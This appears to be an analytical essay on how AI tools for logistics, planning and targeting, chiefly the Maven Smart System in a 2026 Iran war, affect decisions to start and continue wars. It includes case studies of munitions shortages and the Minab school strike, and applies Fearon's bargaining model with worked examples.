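US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world for the other American commands. When the Iran war began in February 2026, its leaders brought data scientists and engineers from another building into the operations centre to sit beside the staff who direct the transport. Vincent (2026) interviewed Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Operators described a problem, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first version of a tool, which they then improved using the operators' comments. In two weeks, the specialists produced about 33 apps in the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for combining data, which commanders also use for targeting.

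One tool searched State Department cables for news that affected transport, such as limits on the use of a country's bases or airspace. Staff would otherwise have read hundreds of pages. Another used data on aircraft movements and cargo flows to summarise the past 24 hours, including how many movements were late. It produced the morning summary for the commander, General Randall Reed, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said that the summary had previously taken four or five people hours to prepare.

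If each of those people had spent four hours on it, the tool saves 16 to 20 hours a day, the work of two or three people. A commander who learns in the morning which shipments are late can also reroute them that day. But a faster summary doesn't speed up a late aircraft or reopen closed airspace. Samuelson's figures measure only apps and seconds, so they don't show whether cargo arrived earlier.

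In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*, Reed said that information technology and "smart" systems helped to "speed up the development of options and decisions" as Transcom sent aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel over more sites. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had also set up two-way sharing of important logistics and personnel data during the war. Stanley runs the Pentagon's AI office and was making a case for its work, so the statement leaves out whatever failed.

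Transportation Command built these apps after the war had started, so they can't have made the president more willing to start it. They are evidence about decisions to continue a war, which are made while ports close and plans go out of date every day.

### The Marine Corps' decision engine

To check whether a distant unit has what it needs, a Marine planner must query several databases, compare supply levels with maintenance records and put the results in a spreadsheet. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes a test of software that would do this for the whole Pacific. The company Tagup sells the program, called Manifest, as a "logistics decision engine".

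The Manifest software combines data on supply and demand. Its supply data cover more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, and it accounts for each part's source and delivery time. For demand, it can use every service request and vehicle repair. Jon Garrity, Tagup's chief executive, said that headquarters have generally planned for a whole region without such detailed records. The Marines want to see whether the software can collect the data, a task that could otherwise take several days, and compare plans within hours by their effects on readiness, cost and risk. Planners can also ask it questions in ordinary language.

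Tagup says that Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 percent and the amount of material handled by 30 percent, with no loss of readiness. These are the seller's own figures for medical supplies, and they don't show how well the program would plan for a battle. Goldfarb and Lindsay warned that peacetime records are a poor guide to battle.

Other parts of the armed forces have similar projects. Stanley mentions a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for the Pacific. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes two generative AI tools, Thunderforge and Stormbreaker, that simulate several courses of action and recommend how to arrange the logistics.

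Faster planning tools could give leaders more options. A staff that needs days to work out one plan may bring two or three to a meeting. If each plan took hours, the staff could bring ten, including larger operations that it would not otherwise have had time to examine. The staff could also use the time saved to look for faults in the plan the leader already likes. A numerical risk estimate may make a plan seem better understood than it is, because the inventories and repair records it is based on contain little about what the enemy will do.

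### How many days faster planning saves

Suppose that a deployment takes 10 days to plan and 30 days to load and sail. If software makes the planning ten times faster, the planning takes one day and the whole deployment 31 days instead of 40. As a formula:

total time = (planning time ÷ speed-up) + movement time

| Case | Planning | Loading and sailing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10 days | 30 days | 40 days |
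| Planning twice as fast | 5 days | 30 days | 35 days |
| Planning ten times as fast | 1 day | 30 days | 31 days |
| Planning a hundred times as fast | 0.1 days | 30 days | 30.1 days |
| No software, half the loading and sailing | 10 days | 15 days | 25 days |
| Planning ten times as fast, half the loading and sailing | 1 day | 15 days | 16 days |

Even if planning were instant, loading and sailing would still take 30 days. Faster planning could also save less than nine days, because armies keep plans ready for likely wars and can begin loading before the details are final.

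Storing equipment near a likely war saves more time than faster planning. Gillett studied 52 crises since 1945 in which the United States openly deployed conventional forces. On average, the first forces arrived about 15 days after the crisis began where it already had people, infrastructure and stocks in the region, and about 49 days after where it did not. The 34-day gap is nearly four times the saving from faster planning in the example. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the count includes the time leaders took to decide, and they may decide sooner about regions where they already keep forces.

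A crisis in 1994 shows how stored equipment can speed a deployment. When Iraq moved two divisions towards Kuwait again, the United States flew in 4,000 combat troops and equipped them within two days, and had 36,000 more on the way within three. Gillett compares this with 30 days for the Gulf War deployment, presumably meaning the time the first forces took to arrive, and attributes the improvement to three years of building sites and storing equipment in the region.

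Planning makes up more of the delay once a war is under way. If an airfield closes and a detour takes two days to plan and one day to fly, planning ten times faster cuts the delay from three days to 1.2, or by 60 percent, compared with 22.5 percent for the first deployment. Staffs repeat this kind of work throughout a campaign, so faster planning probably helps a leader more in prolonging a war than in starting one.

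### Fuel, ships and missiles

Soon after the Iran war began, the US Navy lost its main fuel supply in the Middle East when Iranian attacks on American bases and nearby infrastructure effectively shut down the regional logistics hub it had relied on for 25 years. Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics*, reports that Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships, set up what its director of maritime operations, Robert Hein, called a "tanker treadmill", in which commercial tankers sail in and out of the area continuously. The command equipped the tankers to refuel oilers, the Navy's own refuelling ships, at sea. Because the Navy is short of oilers, the command was also adding equipment to let the tankers refuel other kinds of ship.

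The Navy kept fighting without its hub, but it used more ships and had help from private companies. Software may have helped schedule the tankers, though Hein credited the companies' ideas. Reed said the American command for the Pacific was also helping, mainly with fuel.

Missiles were harder to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* gives figures for August 2026. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down incoming missiles, and Tomahawks are long-range cruise missiles that strike land targets.

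| Weapon | Used in the Iran war | Left | Made per year | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | more than 1,500 | fewer than 830 | 600 | about 3 years |
| THAAD interceptor | about 40% of 452 | fewer than 280 | 96 | about 2 years |
| Tomahawk | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | at most 200 | at least 5 years |

The last entry for the Tomahawk comes from dividing the stock used by yearly production. A new missile arrives 34 months after it is ordered. Stocks were already low when the war began. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that American forces fired 150 THAAD interceptors during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and at least 135 Tomahawks in an earlier campaign against the Houthis in Yemen.

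Planning software could show where the remaining interceptors are and which base needs them most. The Pentagon reduced its stocks in Asia and Europe by moving weapons to the Middle East. A platform that finds targets faster also lets a commander use up long-range missiles sooner.

The United States still had plenty of ordinary bombs and shells, but pilots using short-range weapons must fly close to their targets, where the enemy may shoot them down. Running short of Tomahawks therefore brings back some of the danger whose absence made the air campaign politically bearable, and automating supply work does not remove that danger.

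### What advisers warned and what Trump did

Responsible Statecraft quotes a Washington Post report that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned President Trump at a White House meeting before the war that defending Israel and supporting Ukraine had significantly depleted American munitions. According to press reports summarised on 23 February in AFP's *Top US military officer warns of Iran strike risks* (2026), Caine also thought that a lack of allied support would put American personnel in more danger.

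Trump attacked five days later. He had publicly claimed that Caine thought the war would be "easily won". On 2 March he wrote that the country had a "virtually unlimited supply" of some munitions (Sherman, 2026, *Trump said US has a ‘virtually unlimited supply’ of munitions*). The warning therefore reached the president but didn't stop him. He may not have believed it, or he may have expected to win before stocks ran low, since Caine was mainly concerned about a long campaign.

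The shortage seems to have mattered more in July. By then the ceasefire had collapsed, and the United States had been bombing Iran for about two weeks. Vice President JD Vance had admitted in the spring that he was worried about munitions. At a White House meeting on 24 July, he and Caine expressed concern about escalation, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). The bombing paused. PBS's *Mediators see progress in efforts to halt Iran war* reports three days without attacks by either side, while Qatar and Pakistan led efforts to restore the ceasefire.

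Trump had appeared ready to approve a "massive" new operation. Cohen, in *Trump's top general is 'looking for an off-ramp' from Iran war*, cites a senior official as saying that Trump backed off after Middle Eastern allies told him they feared Iranian attacks on their energy infrastructure. Munitions were another, partly overlapping factor, because Gulf officials had pointed out that a shortage of American air defences would leave them less able to withstand Iran's retaliation.

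Trump denied that munitions were the reason. He said that the United States had "far more than we need", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes*. Analysts cited in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) also thought the country could still escalate to full-scale war. Most accounts of how the shortage affected decisions come from unnamed officials, and those who wanted the war to end had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the allies would have been less afraid if they had expected enough interceptors to protect them. Most likely, low stocks didn't restrain the decision to start the war but helped to restrain its widening in July.

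Cohen reports that low stocks were also one reason the Pentagon and the regional command began to reconsider their strategy, and that an official there sent out an email asking for unconventional ways to pressure Iran. The restraint may be temporary. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reports that Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress. In an interview broadcast eleven days later, he said the United States would see what happened after 1 January, and The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) cites a New York Times report that he was considering extensive new strikes.

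One episode is a reason for caution about relying on better estimates. The Washington Post's *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns* (2026) reports that in late July, Trump demanded to know why he had apparently been misled about the shortages. Stanley had told Congress in May that Maven gave everyone from field operators to the president a single shared view of operations, but didn't mention whether that view included missile stocks. Even if it did, people still present the numbers to a president. In one meeting, Caine raised the depleted stocks but also told Trump that American forces "could absolutely wreck them", and a listener could easily remember only the second part.

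### What shorter preparation takes away

Seventy days passed between President Bush's announcement of reinforcements for the Gulf in November 1990 and the first bombing of Iraq. The Senate hearings, the UN vote, the Geneva meeting and the vote in Congress would still have fitted if planning software had saved nine of those days, but not if the whole period had lasted two weeks. Forces and supplies already near the enemy threaten this time for debate more than planning software does. The software adds to the threat mainly where nearby forces and supplies have already cut the time needed for movement.

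Time to object also doesn't help much if a leader can ignore the objections. American and Iranian negotiators were still talking in February 2026. According to *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* (Davenport, 2026), Iran had agreed in those talks never to have a nuclear weapon, though the two sides still disagreed about uranium enrichment. Trump attacked without a vote in Congress, despite the polls and Caine's warning. A few more weeks might have produced a deal, but he had already had time to hear the case against the war. In July, by contrast, a short delay was enough, because the objections came from governments whose territory Iran could hit.

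Faster planning can also give a leader more time to think. Suppose an ally can hold out for 40 days. If help takes 40 days to arrive, the leader must send it at once, but if faster planning cuts that to 31, the leader has nine days for diplomacy first. This works when an enemy sets the deadline. A leader who chooses to start a war does not have to spend the nine days on talks and may attack sooner instead.

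Faster planning also leaves staff officers less time for second thoughts. Officers who spend ten days building a plan learn where it is weak because they have to find the ships and call the ports themselves, and some of them will tell their superiors. Officers who receive a finished plan after one day know less about it, so they are less able to object. They could spend the other nine days checking it, unless their commander treats it as ready.

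## Automated intelligence analysis and the supply of targets

Automating intelligence analysis could affect decisions to use force mainly by giving leaders more targets, sooner, than a staff could find by hand. The best-documented case is the Iran war, in which American forces prepared strikes with the Maven Smart System. Transportation Command also built its logistics apps on that platform.

### How a target is made

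To bomb Iran's air defences, an air force needs a list of particular launchers, radars and bunkers, with a location for each and a reason to attack it. Soldiers call the steps that lead to an attack the kill chain. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect images and signals. An analyst notices an object and works out what it is and who uses it. Someone then checks that the information is still true and looks for civilians nearby. Military lawyers advise whether the laws of war permit the attack, planners choose a weapon, and a commander approves or refuses. After the strike, analysts study the damage and may put the target back on the list.

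Most of the labour used to go into the early steps of intelligence analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimates in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that staff spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

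Maven puts these sources on one map, and the version that Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 of them. The table combines CSIS's account with the list of AI-assisted targeting tasks in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by the British defence institute RUSI.

| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines feeds from many sensors | Decide where to look |
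| Detection | Draws a box around possible targets in images | Confirm or reject the label |
| Identification | Classifies objects, summarises reports | Judge what the object is and who uses it |
| Checking | Can warn that intelligence is old | Find newer evidence |
| Legal review | Estimates civilian harm | Advise on whether the attack is lawful |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | Select one |
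| Approval | Sends the order | Decide |
| Assessment | Gathers damage reports, suggests new targets | Judge whether the strike worked |

Automation saves the most time in collecting intelligence, detecting targets and choosing weapons. Checking targets and legal review depend more on judgment, and people can't do them much faster just because the target list arrives sooner.

Accounts differ on what language models add. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Klare writes that commanders can use Maven with Anthropic's Claude to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a ranked list of points of interest is close to an unapproved target list.

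CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but gives no measurements of accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Shabibi describes a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State's leader. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, but the detection did not establish who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

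### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Advocates of Maven often say that 20 people using it can do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which tested the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the 20-person result to 2022. CSIS quotes a more careful assessment from the 2023–2024 exercises, which found that the corps's cell, with roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets.

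The comparison therefore counts only the people in a targeting cell that reaches a certain speed, not those who collect the intelligence, maintain the software or studied a site months earlier. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the corps was in an exercise, where a wrong target kills nobody. The figure does not cover every kind of strike either, because the corps was mainly directing artillery and missiles. Planning a day's air sorties still takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco discuss shortening that as something AI could do in future.

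A hundredfold gain could lead to a smaller staff or more targets, and Maven's spread suggests more targets. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that the number has since reached about 80,000. The Army also set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Vision of Humanity, a website on conflict research. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

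### The target counts in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Klare gives the White House's breakdown, which includes over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Together these are about 38 percent of the total. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military target, while news organisations reported that civilian buildings were destroyed.

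Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Nobody has published how many of these targets Maven found, and many were on American lists long before the war. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent in one month, but the Pentagon declined to give examples of how people used it.

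CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That seems inconsistent with the invasion of Iraq. On the first day of heavy bombing in March 2003, the coalition flew about 1,700 sorties, many of them without bombs, and launched about 500 cruise missiles. A force with months to prepare could already select enough targets by hand for a very large opening attack. Maven's contribution is easier to see after the first day, when American forces still struck about 320 targets a day for more than five weeks and needed a steady supply of targets.

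### Israel's systems in Gaza

In December 2023, The Guardian reported that the Israeli air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier operations in Gaza, and that the army set up a targeting division in 2019 to fix this. The division used a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day.

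A second system, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, quotes Abraham's finding that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with nearly six years at 20 minutes each. The Israeli military disputes the account. It calls Lavender a database and says that analysts verify each target independently.

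Lavender automates a harder judgment than Maven's image recognition does. A missile launcher can be recognized by its appearance, but membership of an armed group is a matter of degree, and the software has to infer it from patterns in data. Goldfarb and Lindsay class targeting with poor data among the tasks that are risky to automate.

Israel went to war because Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, not because of either system. The systems may help to explain how the bombing continued at such a pace, but they were only part of the cause, since Abraham also reported that commanders had raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike.

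### Starting a war and keeping it supplied

A simple calculation shows why target-finding software should matter more to a war's length than to its beginning. The time that a list lasts depends on how many targets are ready at the start and how quickly analysts replace the ones that have been struck:

days the list lasts = targets ready ÷ (targets struck per day − targets added per day)

| Targets ready | Struck per day | Added per day | List lasts |
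|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 50 | 12 days |
| 6,000 | 300 | 50 | 24 days |
| 3,000 | 300 | 200 | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 300 | 300 | No limit |

The opening attack can use only targets that are ready, and staff can build up that stock over years. A long campaign depends on how many targets are added each day, which is where faster analysis helps most. Software would matter more to the opening attack if a crisis arose in a country that analysts had neglected. The formula also treats all targets as equally worth striking, although later ones are usually less important.

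American officials had worked on possible Iranian targets for several years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying a Washington Post report, reports that they added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. The longer list may have made war more attractive, or staff may have lengthened it because war looked likely, and the additions fit both explanations equally well. No public account of President Trump's decision says that the number of targets influenced it. Leaders also don't need a long list to start using force, as in June 2025, when the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites and then stopped.

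Automated targeting could plausibly have influenced the decision to start the Iran war indirectly. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a president who expected a day like that to end the war would have seen fewer drawbacks to starting it. Feldstein's view fits what followed, but it is his interpretation of the war, not an account of what Trump was told.

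The July fighting gives better evidence about decisions to continue using force. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), relaying the news site Axios, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, recommended a halt after two weeks of strikes. He said the strikes had weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and that most of the targets were gone. Diplomacy led by Oman and a shortage of interceptors also shaped Trump's decision, but the shortage of targets still acted as a limit, even for a force with the most advanced targeting software in the world.

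The limit lasted only as long as the definition of a target stayed the same. Within a week, the United States and Israel were planning to hit Iranian energy infrastructure, although CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* reported that there was no final decision. Power plants and refineries are easy to find without AI. Leaders add them to a target list when they decide to accept the consequences of attacking them, so running out of military targets can push a government to widen a war as well as to stop it. *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported that the two sides were attacking each other again by 2 September. Trump's aides were trying to prevent an escalation because of the coming elections, a reason unrelated to the supply of targets.

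### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to establish that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. Klare reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps still did not show the separation. According to the New York Times, this was partly because Iran's navy, though a priority for Trump,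 had not been one for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused more on Iran's missiles.

Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to Klare, the preliminary assessment found that the school was put on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. RUSI calls the strike a human error but considers it almost certain that AI tools had some part in preparing it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

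Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is right, officials skipped the checks before the Minab strike because they wanted a long list of targets quickly, not because they trusted the software too much. Automation may have added to the pressure to skip them by making the other steps fast.

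More targets also mean more mistakes unless accuracy improves at the same rate. If one target in a thousand is wrong, a campaign of 1,300 strikes would include about one error, and a campaign of 13,000 about 13. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies current practice can repeat the error faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

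The Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school in Iran, an American official told the Associated Press (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reports that a separate investigation began in March. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation, and the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The bombing continued for more than five weeks after the school was hit.

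### AI in the decision to go to war

A group of scholars led by Toni Erskine, an Australian political theorist, studies what could happen if AI moves from choosing targets to advising on whether to fight. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could enter that decision. A machine might start a conflict by itself, for example by answering a cyberattack automatically. The more modest route, and the only one that automates a support role, is a decision-support system, which gathers data and proposes options while a person decides. Such a system might predict an enemy's moves or recommend a response.

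Erskine and Miller think national leaders will soon use such systems directly. Their evidence so far is mostly early signs, such as reported tests of software that predicts attacks, and the indirect influence that AI already has through intelligence analysis. Their warnings are therefore arguments about what is likely, supported by research on how people use computers in other fields.

Their main worry is that leaders will trust these systems too much. People tend to accept a computer's output, which is known as automation bias, and fluent language models may strengthen this tendency because they seem to reason and weigh moral questions. A leader who mistakes a prediction for a considered judgment may stop asking how certain it is. Leaders might also feel that the system shares the responsibility, which would make grave decisions easier. In her report to the United Nations, Erskine puts the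 displacement of human judgment first among four such complications.

Renic is more concerned with the questions that leaders stop asking. Just war theory traditionally holds that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Software can compare arsenals and budgets, but it can't easily measure an enemy's will to fight or determine what would count as success. American officials in Vietnam relied on body counts and misjudged their opponents' endurance. Renic argues that before the 2011 intervention in Libya, an AI system would surely have predicted a quick military victory. The prediction would have been correct, but the country then fell apart. He also fears a bias towards action, like that of goalkeepers who dive at penalties when they might do better to stand still. He proposes keeping some slack in the process so that people have time to deliberate.

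The same technology could in principle prevent mistaken wars. Renic concedes that leaders have regularly overestimated their chances, underestimated the cost, and gone to war out of fear or a wish for revenge. A program has no career interests or desire to please the president that could bias its forecasts. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly. A better forecast might have kept Vladimir Putin from invading, if he had believed it. But the experts were wrong largely because they underestimated Ukraine's will to resist, the kind of factor that Renic says data capture badly.

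Automation may also leave fewer analysts able to dissent. Before the invasion of Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected to the claim that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. Such objections need analysts who know the evidence well and work separately from the others. If every agency reads the same summary on one platform, an error in the data will reach all of them, and fewer people will know enough to notice. No one has yet shown this happening, and it is not inevitable. If Cukor's 97 percent is even roughly right, software that gathers the data could give analysts far more time to question it. But the armed forces would have to use the saved time that way, and in the Iran war they seem to have used much of it to produce more targets.

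Good analysis also has to reach a leader who will act on it. The State Department's objection did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, nor did General Caine's warnings about munitions prevent the attack on Iran. According to *US's Own Reports Find Further Strikes on Iran Are Futile* (Zhang, 2026), American intelligence analysts judged in July 2026 that further strikes would be futile. The bombing paused a few days later, but by then there were several other reasons to stop.

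## How an adversary reads and answers a cheaper war

Lower costs may make a country readier to fight, but whether there is a war also depends on its adversary, which can give way, refuse, or find some other way to hurt the first country. Political scientists usually study these choices as bargaining between two countries that want the same thing and could each fight for it. Fearon (1995) set out the standard model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why countries sometimes fight even though both would gain by agreeing beforehand to whatever the fighting would have settled, since war destroys lives and money.

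### The bargaining range

Suppose that countries A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB. A does better with any settlement that gives it more than p − cA, and B does better with any settlement that gives A less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer every settlement between those two points to war:

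p − cA < A's share < p + cB

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

In Fearon's example, two sides have $100 to divide. Each has an even chance of winning it all, and fighting costs each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 is better than war for both. Suppose one side automates its support forces and its cost falls to $10. War is then worth $40 to that side, but any split that gives it between $41 and $69 is still better than war for both sides.

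Lower costs narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but they do not cause war by themselves. They may only get the automating government better peace terms. If the other side makes the final offer and knows about the automation, it has to offer just over $40 instead of just over $30 to avoid war.

Costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so if two countries have little to gain from each other, cA and cB are large even when a war would do little damage. Fearon treats each country as a single decision-maker. He sets aside leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. The arithmetic still works if cA stands for the leader's own cost, which is what Kant's monarch and an elected president would weigh.

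### When one side doesn't know the other's costs

Fearon's main explanation for war is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. In a simple version, A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A knows its own cost of war and the odds of winning, but it knows only that B's cost is between m and m + W, with every value equally likely. W measures how unsure A is about B's cost.

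1. If A demands a share x, B keeps 1 − x by accepting and gets 1 − p − cB by fighting. B therefore fights if cB is less than x − p.
2. The chance of that is (x − p − m) ÷ W.
3. A gets x if B accepts and p − cA if B fights. Averaging the two by their chances, A does best by demanding x = p + (m + W − cA) ÷ 2.
4. Putting that demand into step 2 gives the chance of war:

chance of war = 1/2 − (cA + m) ÷ 2W

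If the result is zero or negative, A asks only for p + m, which B is sure to accept.

If p = 0.5, W = 0.4, and cA = m = 0.1, A can demand 0.6 without risking war. Demanding 0.7 gives A slightly more on average, 0.625, even though B will then fight one time in four. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a state that offers more makes peace more likely but keeps less for itself.

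| Case | cA | m | W | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 25% |
| A's cost halves | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.725 | 31.25% |
| A's cost and m halve | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 37.5% |
| A's cost, m and W all halve | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 25% |

When only A's cost falls, A loses less if B refuses, so it risks a higher demand. When m falls as well, A goes back to demanding 0.7, but B has less to fear from war and refuses more often. When W also halves, A knows B's position better and gains less from risking a high demand, and the risk of war returns to its original level. The chance of war depends on how large the costs are compared with the uncertainty.

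When war becomes cheaper for both sides, whether the risk rises therefore depends on how B's cost falls. If automation cuts B's cost by 0.05 regardless of its starting value, A is just as unsure of that cost as before, and the risk rises to 37.5 percent. If automation halves B's cost, the range of possible values narrows from 0.1–0.5 to 0.05–0.25, and the risk stays at 25 percent.

By the same formula, A risks war only if cA is below W − m, which is 0.3 at the starting point. Since cA is A's cost divided by the value it puts on the stakes, a war that costs A 30 units is worth risking only over stakes worth more than 100. If the cost falls to 15, stakes worth more than 50 are enough. In this model, the minimum stakes for using force fall in proportion to A's cost.

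Automating support removes only part of that cost. Resupply accounted for at most about 12 percent of Army casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. If cA consisted only of casualties and machines prevented all the resupply casualties, the chance of war would rise from 25 to 26.5 percent. Driverless fuel trucks alone, which might have prevented about 4 percent of casualties, would raise it to 25.5 percent. But cA includes more than casualties, and automation might reduce it more in a war that would otherwise require a large call-up of reservists. The starting numbers are all invented, so the results show the direction and rough proportion of the effect, not the risk of any real war.

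A can't solve its problem by asking B whether it would fight, because if A demanded less whenever B said yes, B would always say yes and A would learn nothing. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

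Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it is costly enough that a state unwilling to fight would rather not send it. His examples include mobilising troops and keeping them abroad, both of which take a lot of support work.

### AI changes more than costs

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) applies the bargaining model to military AI, including AI for logistics and administration. AI could change the power to win, the costs of war, what each side demands, and uncertainty about any of these. He argues that the net effect on war and peace is indeterminate because these can move in different directions.

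The formula shows how this can happen. Each row below changes one thing from the starting point, where the chance of war was 25 percent.

| Change | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning rises to 0.55, and B knows it | 0.75 | 25% |
| A's chance of winning rises to 0.55, and B doesn't know it | 0.725 | 31.25% |
| A can do B more harm, so m doubles to 0.2 | 0.75 | 12.5% |

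If both sides know that A has become stronger, A demands more and B concedes more, so the chance of war doesn't change. Lindsay similarly expects known improvements to bring concessions more than fighting. If B doesn't know this and doesn't guess it from the higher demand, the effect is the same as halving A's cost. A expects more from a war than B thinks A should, and B turns down a demand it might have accepted had it known.

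When a country automates support work, the hidden strength it gains may matter more than the lives it saves. An adversary can count tanks in satellite photographs, but it can't see how well a maintenance program predicts failures or how quickly a staff can reroute fuel. Lindsay notes that a country can't use a capability as a threat if revealing it would let the enemy prepare against it. Logistics software is often less secret, and its makers advertise it, but an adversary has little reason to believe their claims. In the calculation, A makes the same higher demand and faces the same higher risk of war even if it overrates its software.

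Fearon describes a case of hidden strength from 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain that their forces could defeat Japan and so made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe such claims.

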